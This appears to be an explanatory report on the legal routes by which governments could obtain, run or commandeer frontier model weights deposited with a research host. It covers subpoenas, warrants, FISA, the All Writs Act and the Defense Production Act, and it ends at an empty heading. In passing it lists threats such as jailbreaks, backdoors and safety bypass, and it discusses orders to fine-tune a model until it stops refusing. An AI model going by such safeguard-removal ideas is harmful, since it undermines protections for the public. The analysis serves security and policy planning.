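# Government demands on frontier model weights held by a research host

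## What is a weight deposit, and how can a government reach it?

In a weight deposit, an AI company (the developer) places a copy of one of its models with an independent research institution (the host) so that outside scientists can study the model more closely than the company's public service allows. The developer keeps its own copy, while the host guards the deposited one and supplies the computers to run it. The government of the country where the host has its premises, staff and bank accounts can send it orders, and in some cases other governments can too.

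Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model converts text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications by the weights. The weights are enough to run the model when combined with its architecture, the plan for how those multiplications connect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through controlled interfaces, such as a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The weights stay private. Officials have little reason to seize an open-weight model, since anyone can download it.

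### Why some research needs more than an API

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, which ordinary API users have, a researcher can ask the model any question but sees only the answer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). With white-box access, a researcher can see all the activations, compute gradients (how much a result would shift if each weight changed slightly) and fine-tune the model, which means training it further. The paper pairs each kind of access with an amount of documentation and labels the three levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

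This scale reflects a worry about false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous capability that the model has. Testers limited to prompts must find one that reveals the capability, but access to activations gives them other ways to detect it. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which adversarial testing was more effective with such access than with queries alone. Time also matters, and they note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

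How much access a researcher needs depends on the research. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) surveyed published papers and interviewed researchers. They found that most evaluations at that time required only the ability to sample a model's answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how and why a model behaves as it does, often required inspecting and changing the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. The survey is three years old, but a commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, similarly says that people who want to use a model for their own work can manage with a good API, while people who want to study it need fine-tuning and access to its internals.

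In 2026, developers have mostly not handed over model weights, even to testers with privileged access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API in June. METR could test a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published result.

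Weights may not have to leave the developer, which could build an API that returns activations or runs fine-tuning jobs while the weights stay on its own servers. Bucknall and Trager recommended such a "research API", and Charnock and colleagues list this sort of "structured access" among the ways to contain the security risk. A good research API would remove a fair part of the case for deposits. But the developer would still decide which operations the API permits, and could retire a model before anyone had replicated a result on it. With a deposit, someone other than the developer holds a fixed version of the model.

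### What a host would do

The developer would deliver the weights, the architecture and the code needed to run them. The host would load these onto machines cut off from the internet, vet the researchers, let them run experiments inside the facility, check what they take out, and delete the copy when the agreement ends. Hurel and colleagues propose controls for outside evaluators that would apply here almost unchanged: environments from which nobody can export files, logs of every session, security screening of staff, and contract terms on destroying data. In a stricter version, the host would store only encrypted weights and the developer would keep the key.

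There is no well-known public case of a frontier developer depositing closed weights with an independent host. The outside-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 work differently, as the next paragraphs describe. A private deposit under a confidentiality agreement might leave no public trace, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that none exists. But it also means there is no known record of how a host responded to a government demand for deposited weights.

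Two existing practices resemble a weight deposit. In February 2023 Meta sent its new language model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure. A research host would instead keep a single copy and bring researchers to it. Developers also keep closed weights on machines they rent from cloud companies. The cloud company stores them for the developer's own business and doesn't give outside scientists access. But like a research host, it is separate from the developer and can receive government orders, so the exposure that comes with a deposit is not wholly new.

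### The alternative of bringing researchers to the developer

In late 2026 the developers chose to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced this kind of access for a team from METR. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though it can require redactions.

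METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the team's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who work under protocols that include a secure on-site environment, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that description. Transluce's staff get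 six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves the individuals, decides on any request for more access, and bars publication of results on models it uses only internally. Some of the access is still deep. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code and training data, as each evaluation requires. Goodfire's researchers will also analyse model internals, which shows that white-box research can be done on the developer's premises.

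Embedding evaluators in a company also lets them examine things that a deposit would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, and that much depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. A host with only the finished weights would face the same limitation. Deposited training checkpoints would partly address it, but they would not show how the company monitors its models. A deposit could offer time, repeatable experiments on a fixed version, and (if the contract allows) researchers and publications that the developer does not choose.

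Embedding an evaluator in the developer's San Francisco office exposes the weights to governments less than depositing them with a research host does, because a deposit creates a second copy and adds a second custodian.

### How portable a copy is

Take a model with one trillion parameters, a round figure, since developers of closed models seldom publish the real one. A common storage format uses two bytes for each parameter:

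10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or two terabytes.

The model's weights take up roughly two terabytes at their stored precision. They fit on a portable drive, and a network link running at ten gigabits a second can move them in about 27 minutes. Running the model is harder, because the processors need roughly two terabytes of fast memory between them just to hold the weights, but a government that wants the model badly enough can buy or borrow suitable machines.

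Seizing a copy of the weights is therefore much like photographing a document, because the developer keeps its own copy and can go on serving customers. But the developer loses exclusive control, perhaps without noticing. It cannot get that control back, because even if officials return the drive, the developer cannot verify that they kept no copy.

A government with power over the developer can already demand the weights from it, so a deposit gives that government little it could not have sought before. A deposit adds danger if the host is subject to a different government that previously had no way to reach the weights. It also adds danger if the host is subject to the same government but resists less than the developer would, as it may, since a small institute has fewer lawyers than a frontier AI company and less to lose from giving in.

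### Security planning and the missing lawful order

The fullest recent map of what can go wrong when outsiders get access to closed models is the paper by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations, with 39 experts in all. It sorts the dangers into seven categories:

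- model theft, in which an adversary obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one
- model manipulation, such as poisoned data, backdoors or removed safety controls
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards
- accidental exposure
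- credential compromise, in which an adversary exploits an evaluator's stolen login
- access persistence, in which access outlasts the period the parties agreed.

The paper lists weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome. It then rates each category against each type of access. Permission to read a model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure, while permission to change them rates high for manipulation, safety bypass and weaponisation. The ratings, which the paper calls indicative, are expert judgement informed by research and reported incidents.

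The paper treats states only as sponsors of theft. Its scope statement excludes access by regulators and law enforcement, and it never mentions a lawful demand from the host's own government. That limit is reasonable for a paper about evaluators, but a host designed from its list of controls would be built to stop intruders rather than handle legal demands. Multifactor login does little against an official whose warrant names the person holding the login. Investigators can also ask for the session logs kept to catch dishonest researchers. A clause requiring the host to destroy data may conflict with an order to preserve it. The control most likely to help against a government demand is the secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's operator, but how much it helps depends on who controls the keys.

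### Five kinds of order

The most obvious way for a government to reach the weights is a production demand, a legal order such as a subpoena or a search warrant to hand over a copy. An assistance demand orders the host to decrypt the weights, run the model on prompts that officials supply, or fine-tune it until it stops refusing certain requests. A host that cannot meet a production demand because it holds no usable file may still be able to run the model, which would be enough for some official purposes.

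A restriction order limits who may use, receive or move the weights. The host keeps the weights, but research can stop overnight if the order bars half the research team. The US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement of this kind by writing to a single company. In a takeover, the government takes control of the weights, the facility or its computing capacity, and the host has little say afterwards.

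A secrecy order forbids the host to tell anyone, including the developer, about a demand. It transfers nothing by itself, but a developer that doesn't know about a demand cannot challenge it in court or withdraw a key. A production demand is therefore much worse for the developer when it comes with a secrecy order.

### Three links that give a government power

One way a government can reach a weight deposit is through the location of the servers. If they are in London, British police with a valid warrant can enter the building, regardless of who owns the equipment or where the developer is headquartered.

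A government can also reach a deposit through the nationality or presence of the people and companies involved. In 2013 US prosecutors served a warrant on Microsoft, a company in the United States, for emails it could retrieve from its servers in Dublin. Microsoft fought the warrant, and Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers like Microsoft to produce data in their possession, custody or control even when they store it abroad.

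The third is origin, because US export rules continue to apply to controlled goods and technology from the United States after they go abroad. If a controlled item is shipped from California to Toronto, its new holder may need another US licence before sending it on to Singapore. Where such rules cover model weights, a foreign host could also need a US licence before sending US-origin weights to another country.

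Several governments can have power over the same deposit. Suppose a developer in California deposits weights on servers in Toronto, with an institute that also has an office in London. Canada has power through the servers, Britain through the institute's presence, and the United States through the developer and the origin of the weights. These links support different orders. Control over the servers, or over people who can log in to them, lets a government obtain a copy of the weights. The weights' origin mostly lets a government decide who else may have a copy. Moving the servers to another country changes only the link through the servers, and it gives the new country's government power over the deposit.

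## Can US courts and investigators obtain weights from a host?

US courts and investigators can obtain weights from a host if the weights are relevant to a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. If a research institute in Massachusetts keeps a California developer's weights on its own servers, a litigant or a prosecutor could demand a copy with a subpoena, and agents with a warrant could take one. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a surveillance power that people often raise, is much less suited to obtaining weights.

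These powers allow the government to collect evidence or intelligence. If it only wants to use a model, it needs a different legal authority, such as the Defense Production Act. But weights obtained as evidence can still be run like any other copy, so the conditions a court places on them matter.

### Civil subpoenas

Any party to a federal civil lawsuit can subpoena a nonparty under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. *Rule 45. Subpoena*, the text provided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, allows the party's own lawyer to issue and sign the subpoena without a judge seeing it first. The subpoena can demand electronically stored information, which plainly includes weights, in the recipient's possession, custody or control. The requesting side may inspect, copy, test or sample what the recipient produces.

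The main limit is that a request must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and its cost must also be proportionate. This is not a high bar. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's Llama models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Meta's fine-tuning datasets contained their books before seeing them, and only had to show that the request was worthwhile. A copyright plaintiff could make a similar case for weights. If a model can reproduce long passages of a novel, its weights arguably contain a copy of the novel, and tests on the weights would help to show this.

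The lawyer must notify the other parties to the lawsuit before serving the subpoena. A developer outside the lawsuit gets no notice, but the rule doesn't stop the host from telling it. The host has 14 days to object in writing, or less if the deadline for compliance comes sooner. If the host objects, it doesn't have to produce anything until the lawyer gets a court order, and it risks contempt if it defies that order.

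The developer can also go to court, because the rule lets a judge protect anyone "affected by" a subpoena. A judge may quash a subpoena that would disclose a trade secret, but doesn't have to. The judge can instead order production on conditions if the requesting party shows a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship, and ensures that the host receives reasonable compensation.

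A judge must quash or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. According to Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, courts consider, among other factors, how much the requesting party needs the material and whether the recipient is an outsider to the case. Both usually favour the host, since a plaintiff suing the developer can ask the developer for its own copy. They would help much less if the developer had retired the model and the host held the only surviving copy.

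### What courts have ordered from AI companies

Lawsuits against AI developers give some idea of the conditions a judge might set. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another authors' suit, the two sides agreed on a protocol for inspecting OpenAI's training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a secure room with a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. The law firm Sterne Kessler says parties in other cases have borrowed the protocol, and compares such arrangements to the ones litigants already use for source code. Access is usually limited to people cleared to see the most confidential documents under a protective order (a court order limiting the use of disclosed material). In *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), Debevoise expects other courts to follow the balance struck in *Tremblay*, allowing disclosure to the plaintiffs but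 tightly restricting access for everyone else.

Courts have gone further in ordering companies to produce usage records. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that in January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. A host's logs of its researchers' experiments could therefore be easier to obtain than the weights. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) discusses a May 2025 order in the same litigation that required OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. A similar order covering the weights would override a host's promise to delete them when the deposit ended.

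These orders concern data and logs. No well-known order has required a developer to hand over the weights of a closed frontier model, though one could exist under seal. A judge who thought the weights relevant would probably start from the protocols used for training data and let the plaintiff's experts run agreed tests on an isolated machine. A research host would already have a suitable room and machine, so inspection there would be convenient and a demand for a portable copy would be harder to justify.

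Federal agencies can use Rule 45 subpoenas when they are parties to a lawsuit. Many, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, can also issue their own subpoenas. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court set a lenient test for agency subpoenas: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A subpoena from an agency investigating a developer's claims about a model's safety could plausibly meet this test.

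### Grand jury subpoenas and search warrants

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime. In practice prosecutors issue its subpoenas, and they don't need probable cause. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a judge can block a grand jury subpoena as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will yield information relevant to the investigation. Prosecutors could meet that standard if they were investigating an attempted theft of the weights or suspected the developer of lying to investors about what the model can do.

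The host can ask a judge to quash the subpoena as unreasonable or oppressive, and the developer can ask to join the challenge. A promise of confidentiality is a weak ground for a challenge, as Boston College found when prosecutors subpoenaed its archive of interviews about the Northern Ireland conflict.

Grand jury secrecy binds jurors, prosecutors and court staff, but not a person who receives a subpoena, so the host can normally tell the developer about a subpoena unless a separate secrecy order forbids it. The secrecy rule also restricts what prosecutors may do with the weights, but it lets them share foreign intelligence material with intelligence and defence officials to help those officials in their duties. Whether weights would count as such material is unsettled, so a developer can't rely on grand jury secrecy to stop copies from spreading within the government.

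A search warrant is harder on the host because the host can contest it only after the search. A judge issues it without hearing from the host, after finding probable cause to believe that the place to be searched contains evidence of a crime or property connected with one. The warrant must describe the place and the things to be seized. Agents may remove storage devices or copy their contents, and examine them later.

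A judge can issue a warrant to search a host that isn't suspected of a crime. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a warrant that let police search a student newspaper's offices for photographs of a violent demonstration. The host can ask for its property back afterwards, but this helps little once agents have copied a file. An ordinary warrant doesn't stop the host from calling the developer during the search. But a judge can let agents search secretly and tell the host later if immediate notice might, for example, lead someone to destroy evidence.

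### Is a host a "remote computing service"?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets special rules for email and online storage companies. Kerr (2004) explains in *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* that these rules exist because constitutional protection against searches is strongest in the home, while an internet user's files are stored on a company's machines. If the Act covered deposited weights, three things would change.

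- A civil subpoena could no longer obtain them. EFF's *Privacy*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites court decisions refusing civil litigants the contents of stored communications.
- Prosecutors would in practice need a warrant. The Act allows them to use a subpoena for some contents if they notify the customer, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and the Justice Department generally seeks one.
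- A judge could forbid the host to tell anyone, including the developer, on finding reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation.

Whether the Act applies to a research host depends mostly on whether the host offers its service to the public. A host that stores files for a developer most resembles a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *§ 2711. Definitions for chapter* defines as the provision "to the public" of computer storage or processing. A commercial cloud company meets this definition because anyone can become a customer, but a research host may not, because it negotiates each deposit and admits only scientists it has vetted.

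The closest useful case is *Andersen Consulting LLP v. UOP* (Bucklo, 1998). UOP, a petroleum industry company, hired the consultants Andersen in 1992 and gave them access to its internal email. Andersen later sued UOP for disclosing Andersen's messages. The court dismissed the claim because the Act applied only if UOP's email system was available to the public, and giving a hired contractor access was not enough. By that reasoning, a host doesn't serve the public merely because outsiders use its machines.

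The comparison is imperfect because *Andersen Consulting LLP v. UOP* also relied on the fact that UOP was not in the business of providing communication services and used email only as a tool. A host's main work, by contrast, is keeping weights and running experiments on them. A host that published standard terms, accepted deposits from any developer and let any qualified scientist apply would look much more like a public service. The decision also comes from a single trial judge, and other courts are free not to follow it.

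Even a host that served the public might fall outside the Act's ban on disclosing contents. The section, as reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, covers material that a service holds "solely" to provide a customer with storage or processing, if the service has no authority to look at the contents for other purposes. A host whose own staff study the weights would not meet this condition. The material must also have reached the service by electronic transmission or derive from material that did, so weights sent on a drive by courier could fall outside the section.

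The better reading is that a typical research host is not a remote computing service and ordinary subpoena law governs the weights. This makes the file easier for litigants and prosecutors to obtain, but the Act's secrecy orders don't apply to demands for it. If the host rents its servers from a cloud company, the Act covers that company, and prosecutors could serve it with a warrant and a secrecy order that bars it from telling the host. Since 2017, the Justice Department has advised prosecutors to approach the organisation that owns the data first where they can. A host that owns its servers doesn't have to rely on prosecutors following this guidance.

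However, a host that runs an email system for its researchers is probably a provider with respect to their emails, because the Act's definition of an "electronic communication service" does not require the service to be open to the public. A demand for those emails could therefore come with a secrecy order.

### When the servers are abroad

A subpoena to a person or organisation within a US court's jurisdiction can cover weights stored on servers in another country. Judges look at whether the recipient has possession, custody or control of the material, and they differ on what control means. Federal courts in California generally require a legal right to obtain the material. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand did not control its Swiss affiliate's documents because it had no legal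 right to demand them. Federal courts in New York have accepted the practical ability to obtain the material as control.

If a Boston institute owns servers in Toronto and its staff can copy files from them, it has control of those files under both the legal-right test and the practical-ability test. If a separate Canadian foundation owns the servers and has no duty to send anything to Boston, a court applying the legal-right test would probably find that the institute lacks control. But if the institute's staff have administrator logins that let them download the weights, a court applying the practical-ability test could well find that it has control.

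The Microsoft dispute over emails stored in Dublin was about warrants, which traditionally apply only within the United States. Microsoft gave prosecutors the account information stored in the United States but refused to retrieve the messages from Ireland, and a trial judge held it in contempt. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft because it found nothing in the Stored Communications Act showing that Congress meant these warrants to reach data abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided the question, because Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month and prosecutors obtained a new warrant.

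The CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad applies only to companies that the Stored Communications Act covers. A research host that isn't covered gains little, because courts were using ordinary subpoenas to reach records abroad long before the CLOUD Act passed in 2018. In 1984, an appeals court upheld a $1.825 million fine against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a branch in Miami, because it delayed producing records from the Cayman Islands for a US grand jury. The bank had argued that Cayman secrecy law prevented it from complying. Judges weigh foreign law, but a conflict with it doesn't automatically excuse a company from producing records.

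A US court may have no power over a foreign host with no staff, office or business in the United States. Prosecutors would then have to ask the host's own government for help.

### National security letters and FISA business records

A national security letter is a demand for records that senior FBI officials can issue without a judge's approval. The kind they send to communication companies covers a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, if an official certifies that these are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or spying. It doesn't cover the content of messages or model weights. The FBI could perhaps use one to identify a researcher with an account on the host's systems.

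These letters often come with a secrecy order. The host can still speak to a lawyer and to anyone whose help it needs to comply, but that would not normally include the developer. It can also require the government to justify the secrecy before a judge.

FISA's business-records power used to be much broader. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could order the production of "any tangible things" relevant to certain national-security investigations, which could arguably have included a drive with weights on it. Section 215 expired in March 2020, except for some older investigations, and the law reverted to a narrower version. That version covers records of transport carriers, vehicle rental firms, hotels and similar accommodation, and physical storage facilities, and it requires reason to believe that the records pertain to a foreign power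 or its agent. A host guarding deposited drives is arguably a storage facility, but the weights are hardly a record about a foreign agent. A storage facility that receives such an order must not disclose it.

### Does Section 702 reach the weights?

Section 702 allows US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each target. The surveillance court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, and the government then sends directives to communication providers, which must help.

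Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026 under a sunset clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives stay in force until their own expiry dates. Providers can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and the court can hold them in contempt if they defy an order to comply. The court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March, which allows collection until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

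The power was still lapsed on 4 December, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) appeared on the news site anoni.net. Its supporters want to revive it through the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November Congress had not decided whether to include it. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target once the current approval ends. It is less clear whether the government can send a new directive in the meantime to a host that had none before June.

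The argument that Section 702 reaches weights starts from an April 2024 amendment. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions*, "provider" now includes any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, except hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Goitein (2026) objected in testimony to Congress that the change let the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of organisations. A research host with servers probably fits the definition, which does not require a provider to serve the public. A host can therefore be a provider under Section 702 even if it falls outside the Stored Communications Act's definition of a remote computing service.

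Even when the government can send a host a directive, Section 702 limits what it may collect. The law forbids intentionally targeting Americans, American companies or anyone known to be in the United States. It also forbids intentionally collecting a communication if the sender and all the recipients are known to be in the country. When a California developer uploads weights to a Massachusetts host, both parties are American and in the United States. Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, which they select by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. A file of weights stored on a server is not a communication to or from any of those targets.

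The researchers' own traffic is a better fit. If a German scientist in Berlin logs in to the host and sends prompts to the model, the prompts and answers are communications with a foreigner abroad. The government could collect them if it targeted that scientist to acquire foreign intelligence. The collection could also include a fine-tuned copy of the weights if the scientist received one over the same connection. A host that keeps all experiments on offline machines in its own building has no such traffic.

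The strongest case for applying Section 702 to the weights is a deposit by a foreign developer. If a company in Paris uploaded its weights to a host in Massachusetts, the sender would be a foreign company abroad, and the upload would arguably be a communication. The government would still need to target that company for foreign intelligence. Delivering the weights on a drive would avoid the upload.

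An individual FISA search order is a more direct route to the weights. The surveillance court can authorise a secret physical search if it finds probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, that the target owns, uses or possesses the property, and that the property contains foreign intelligence information. If the government suspected a visiting researcher of spying, the order could cover the machines the researcher used. The court can also order the host to assist and to keep the search secret. This power does not depend on Section 702 and remains in force.

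### Can a court make the host run or alter the model?

The best guide to an assistance demand is the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode to a locked work iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, in this case a search warrant.

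Apple objected that the software would endanger other users and that forcing its engineers to write code violated their freedom of speech. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people between two and four weeks. The day before the hearing, the government said that someone else might be able to unlock the phone, and soon dropped the case. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone, reasoning that the All Writs Act could not give courts a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. No appeals court ruled on either dispute.

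Courts therefore still rely on *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let the FBI require a phone company to help install a device recording the numbers dialled from a phone. The justices considered how closely the company was connected with the matter, how much helping would burden it and whether the FBI needed the help. They also noted that the company used such devices itself.

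On this reasoning, a court with a valid warrant could probably make a host decrypt weights with a key it already holds. It could quite possibly make the host run the model on prompts relevant to the investigation, since the host does similar work every day. An order to fine-tune the model until it stopped refusing dangerous requests would be more doubtful. The host could argue, as Apple did, that the government was making it create something harmful that did not exist before. But if its staff routinely fine-tune models, the host would have a weaker argument than Apple's that the order was too burdensome. The All Writs Act only supports orders that a court has some other authority to make, so officials could not rely on it alone to use the host's model for government work.

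## Can the US government commandeer weights for national defence?

If officials want a deposited model for government work rather than as evidence, the main law they can use is the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Officials could probably use it to claim some of a host's computing time, and might be able to make the host run the model. They have a weaker case for demanding a copy of the weights.

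### What remains of the Act

In 1953 Congress let four of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of the four was Title II, which let the president requisition property, so the Act no longer contains an express power to seize a drive containing model weights. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three remaining titles. Title I lets the president give orders to companies, Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and powers to gather information.

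Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved that date to 11 December, and President Trump signed it on 2 September. Without another extension, the power to issue new orders will lapse then. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it each time.

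The administration has kept using the Act in the meantime. Trump invoked it in October to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might not protect a host much, since the president declares national emergencies himself.

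### What Title I lets the president order

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two kinds of power in Title I of the Act. The first is the priority order, which puts the government at the front of the queue to buy something a company already sells. The Pentagon uses these orders routinely, including for software. Under the second, much broader power, the president can make a capable company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government has barely used the allocation power since.

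The Act's definition of a "person" covers associations and state agencies as well as companies, so it includes nonprofit institutes and public universities. A host's processors and staff clearly fall within "services" and "facilities". Weights are less certain, but they may count as "materials", which the Act defines to include products and the technical information that goes with them.

The Act also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition for using Title I. But the statute's wording applies it to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and an order to one host would hardly be such a control.

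Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand something a company doesn't normally provide. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. He doubts it, because Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. Rozenshtein also leans against the government on new products, partly because the Supreme Court is sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from vague wording. But he thinks the government arguably has the stronger case under the allocation power when it wants an existing model on different terms, such as without contractual limits on its use. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, told him that neither side has "a slam dunk" on that question.

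Retraining a model to remove its safeguards looks more like making a new product. The government would still have a stronger legal position than the FBI had against Apple under the All Writs Act, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion.

### What a host could refuse

The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders list grounds for refusal at 15 CFR 700.13. Three of them would matter to a host:

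- the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment
- the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform
- the supplier makes or acquires the item only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The Commerce Department can override the grounds for refusing an order. A promise to someone else is not one of those grounds, so a host could not refuse simply because its agreement with the developer forbids the work. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

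Suppose the Air Force asks a host in Massachusetts to run 10,000 prompts about aircraft maintenance. If the host already runs experiments at the request of outside scientists, it offers that service, and a priority order could put the Air Force first. If it only admits scientists to do their own research on its premises, it can refuse on the grounds that it doesn't run models for customers. It can also insist on its regular terms, such as vetting and a ban on operational use. The government would then need the Commerce Department to override the refusal, or need to use the less tested allocation power.

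An order to fine-tune the model would raise the same issue. Many hosts would offer fine-tuning because research depends on it, so they would find it hard to argue that the order demands a new service. Rozenshtein suggests that a developer might have a free-speech objection to forced retraining if its decisions about how a model behaves count as editorial choices. A host would have more trouble making that argument because someone else made those choices.

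The government can claim computing time more easily than weights, because computing time is an ordinary commercial good and the government can use it without accessing the deposited weights. Under the allocation rules, the Commerce Department can order a supplier to set aside capacity for future priority orders. A host might have to keep a third of its processor hours free for defence work, which would delay its researchers but not expose the developer's secrets.

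The host has its strongest grounds for refusal when the government demands a copy of the weights. It acquires the weights for its own research service, has never sold a copy, and has no right to sell one. The government could reply that the allocation power covers "materials" and that it is asking for an existing file, not a new product. But a priority order is meant for buying things, and the host cannot sell rights it doesn't own. If officials want lawful, lasting use of the model, the developer is the obvious choice for an order, since it can also supply updates and engineers. They might still prefer the host if the developer was resisting or foreign, or if the host had an early checkpoint without the usual safeguards.

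If the host complies, the developer may have no remedy against it. The Act protects anyone who obeys an order from the resulting liability, which can include liability for breach of contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the section containing this protection among those unaffected by the expiry date.

### Demands for information

Title VII lets the government require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer the Act. President Biden used this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, their safety tests, and who owned and possessed the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

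A similar order today could make a developer disclose that it had deposited weights, and could make the host describe its security and list the people with access. A host that had promised its researchers privacy wouldn't welcome this, but the order wouldn't give the government a working model. Officials might argue that the power to inspect property lets them examine the weights themselves. But examining a file to check a company's report is quite different from keeping a copy for defence work. Under the Act, information a company submits in confidence must also stay confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

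### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

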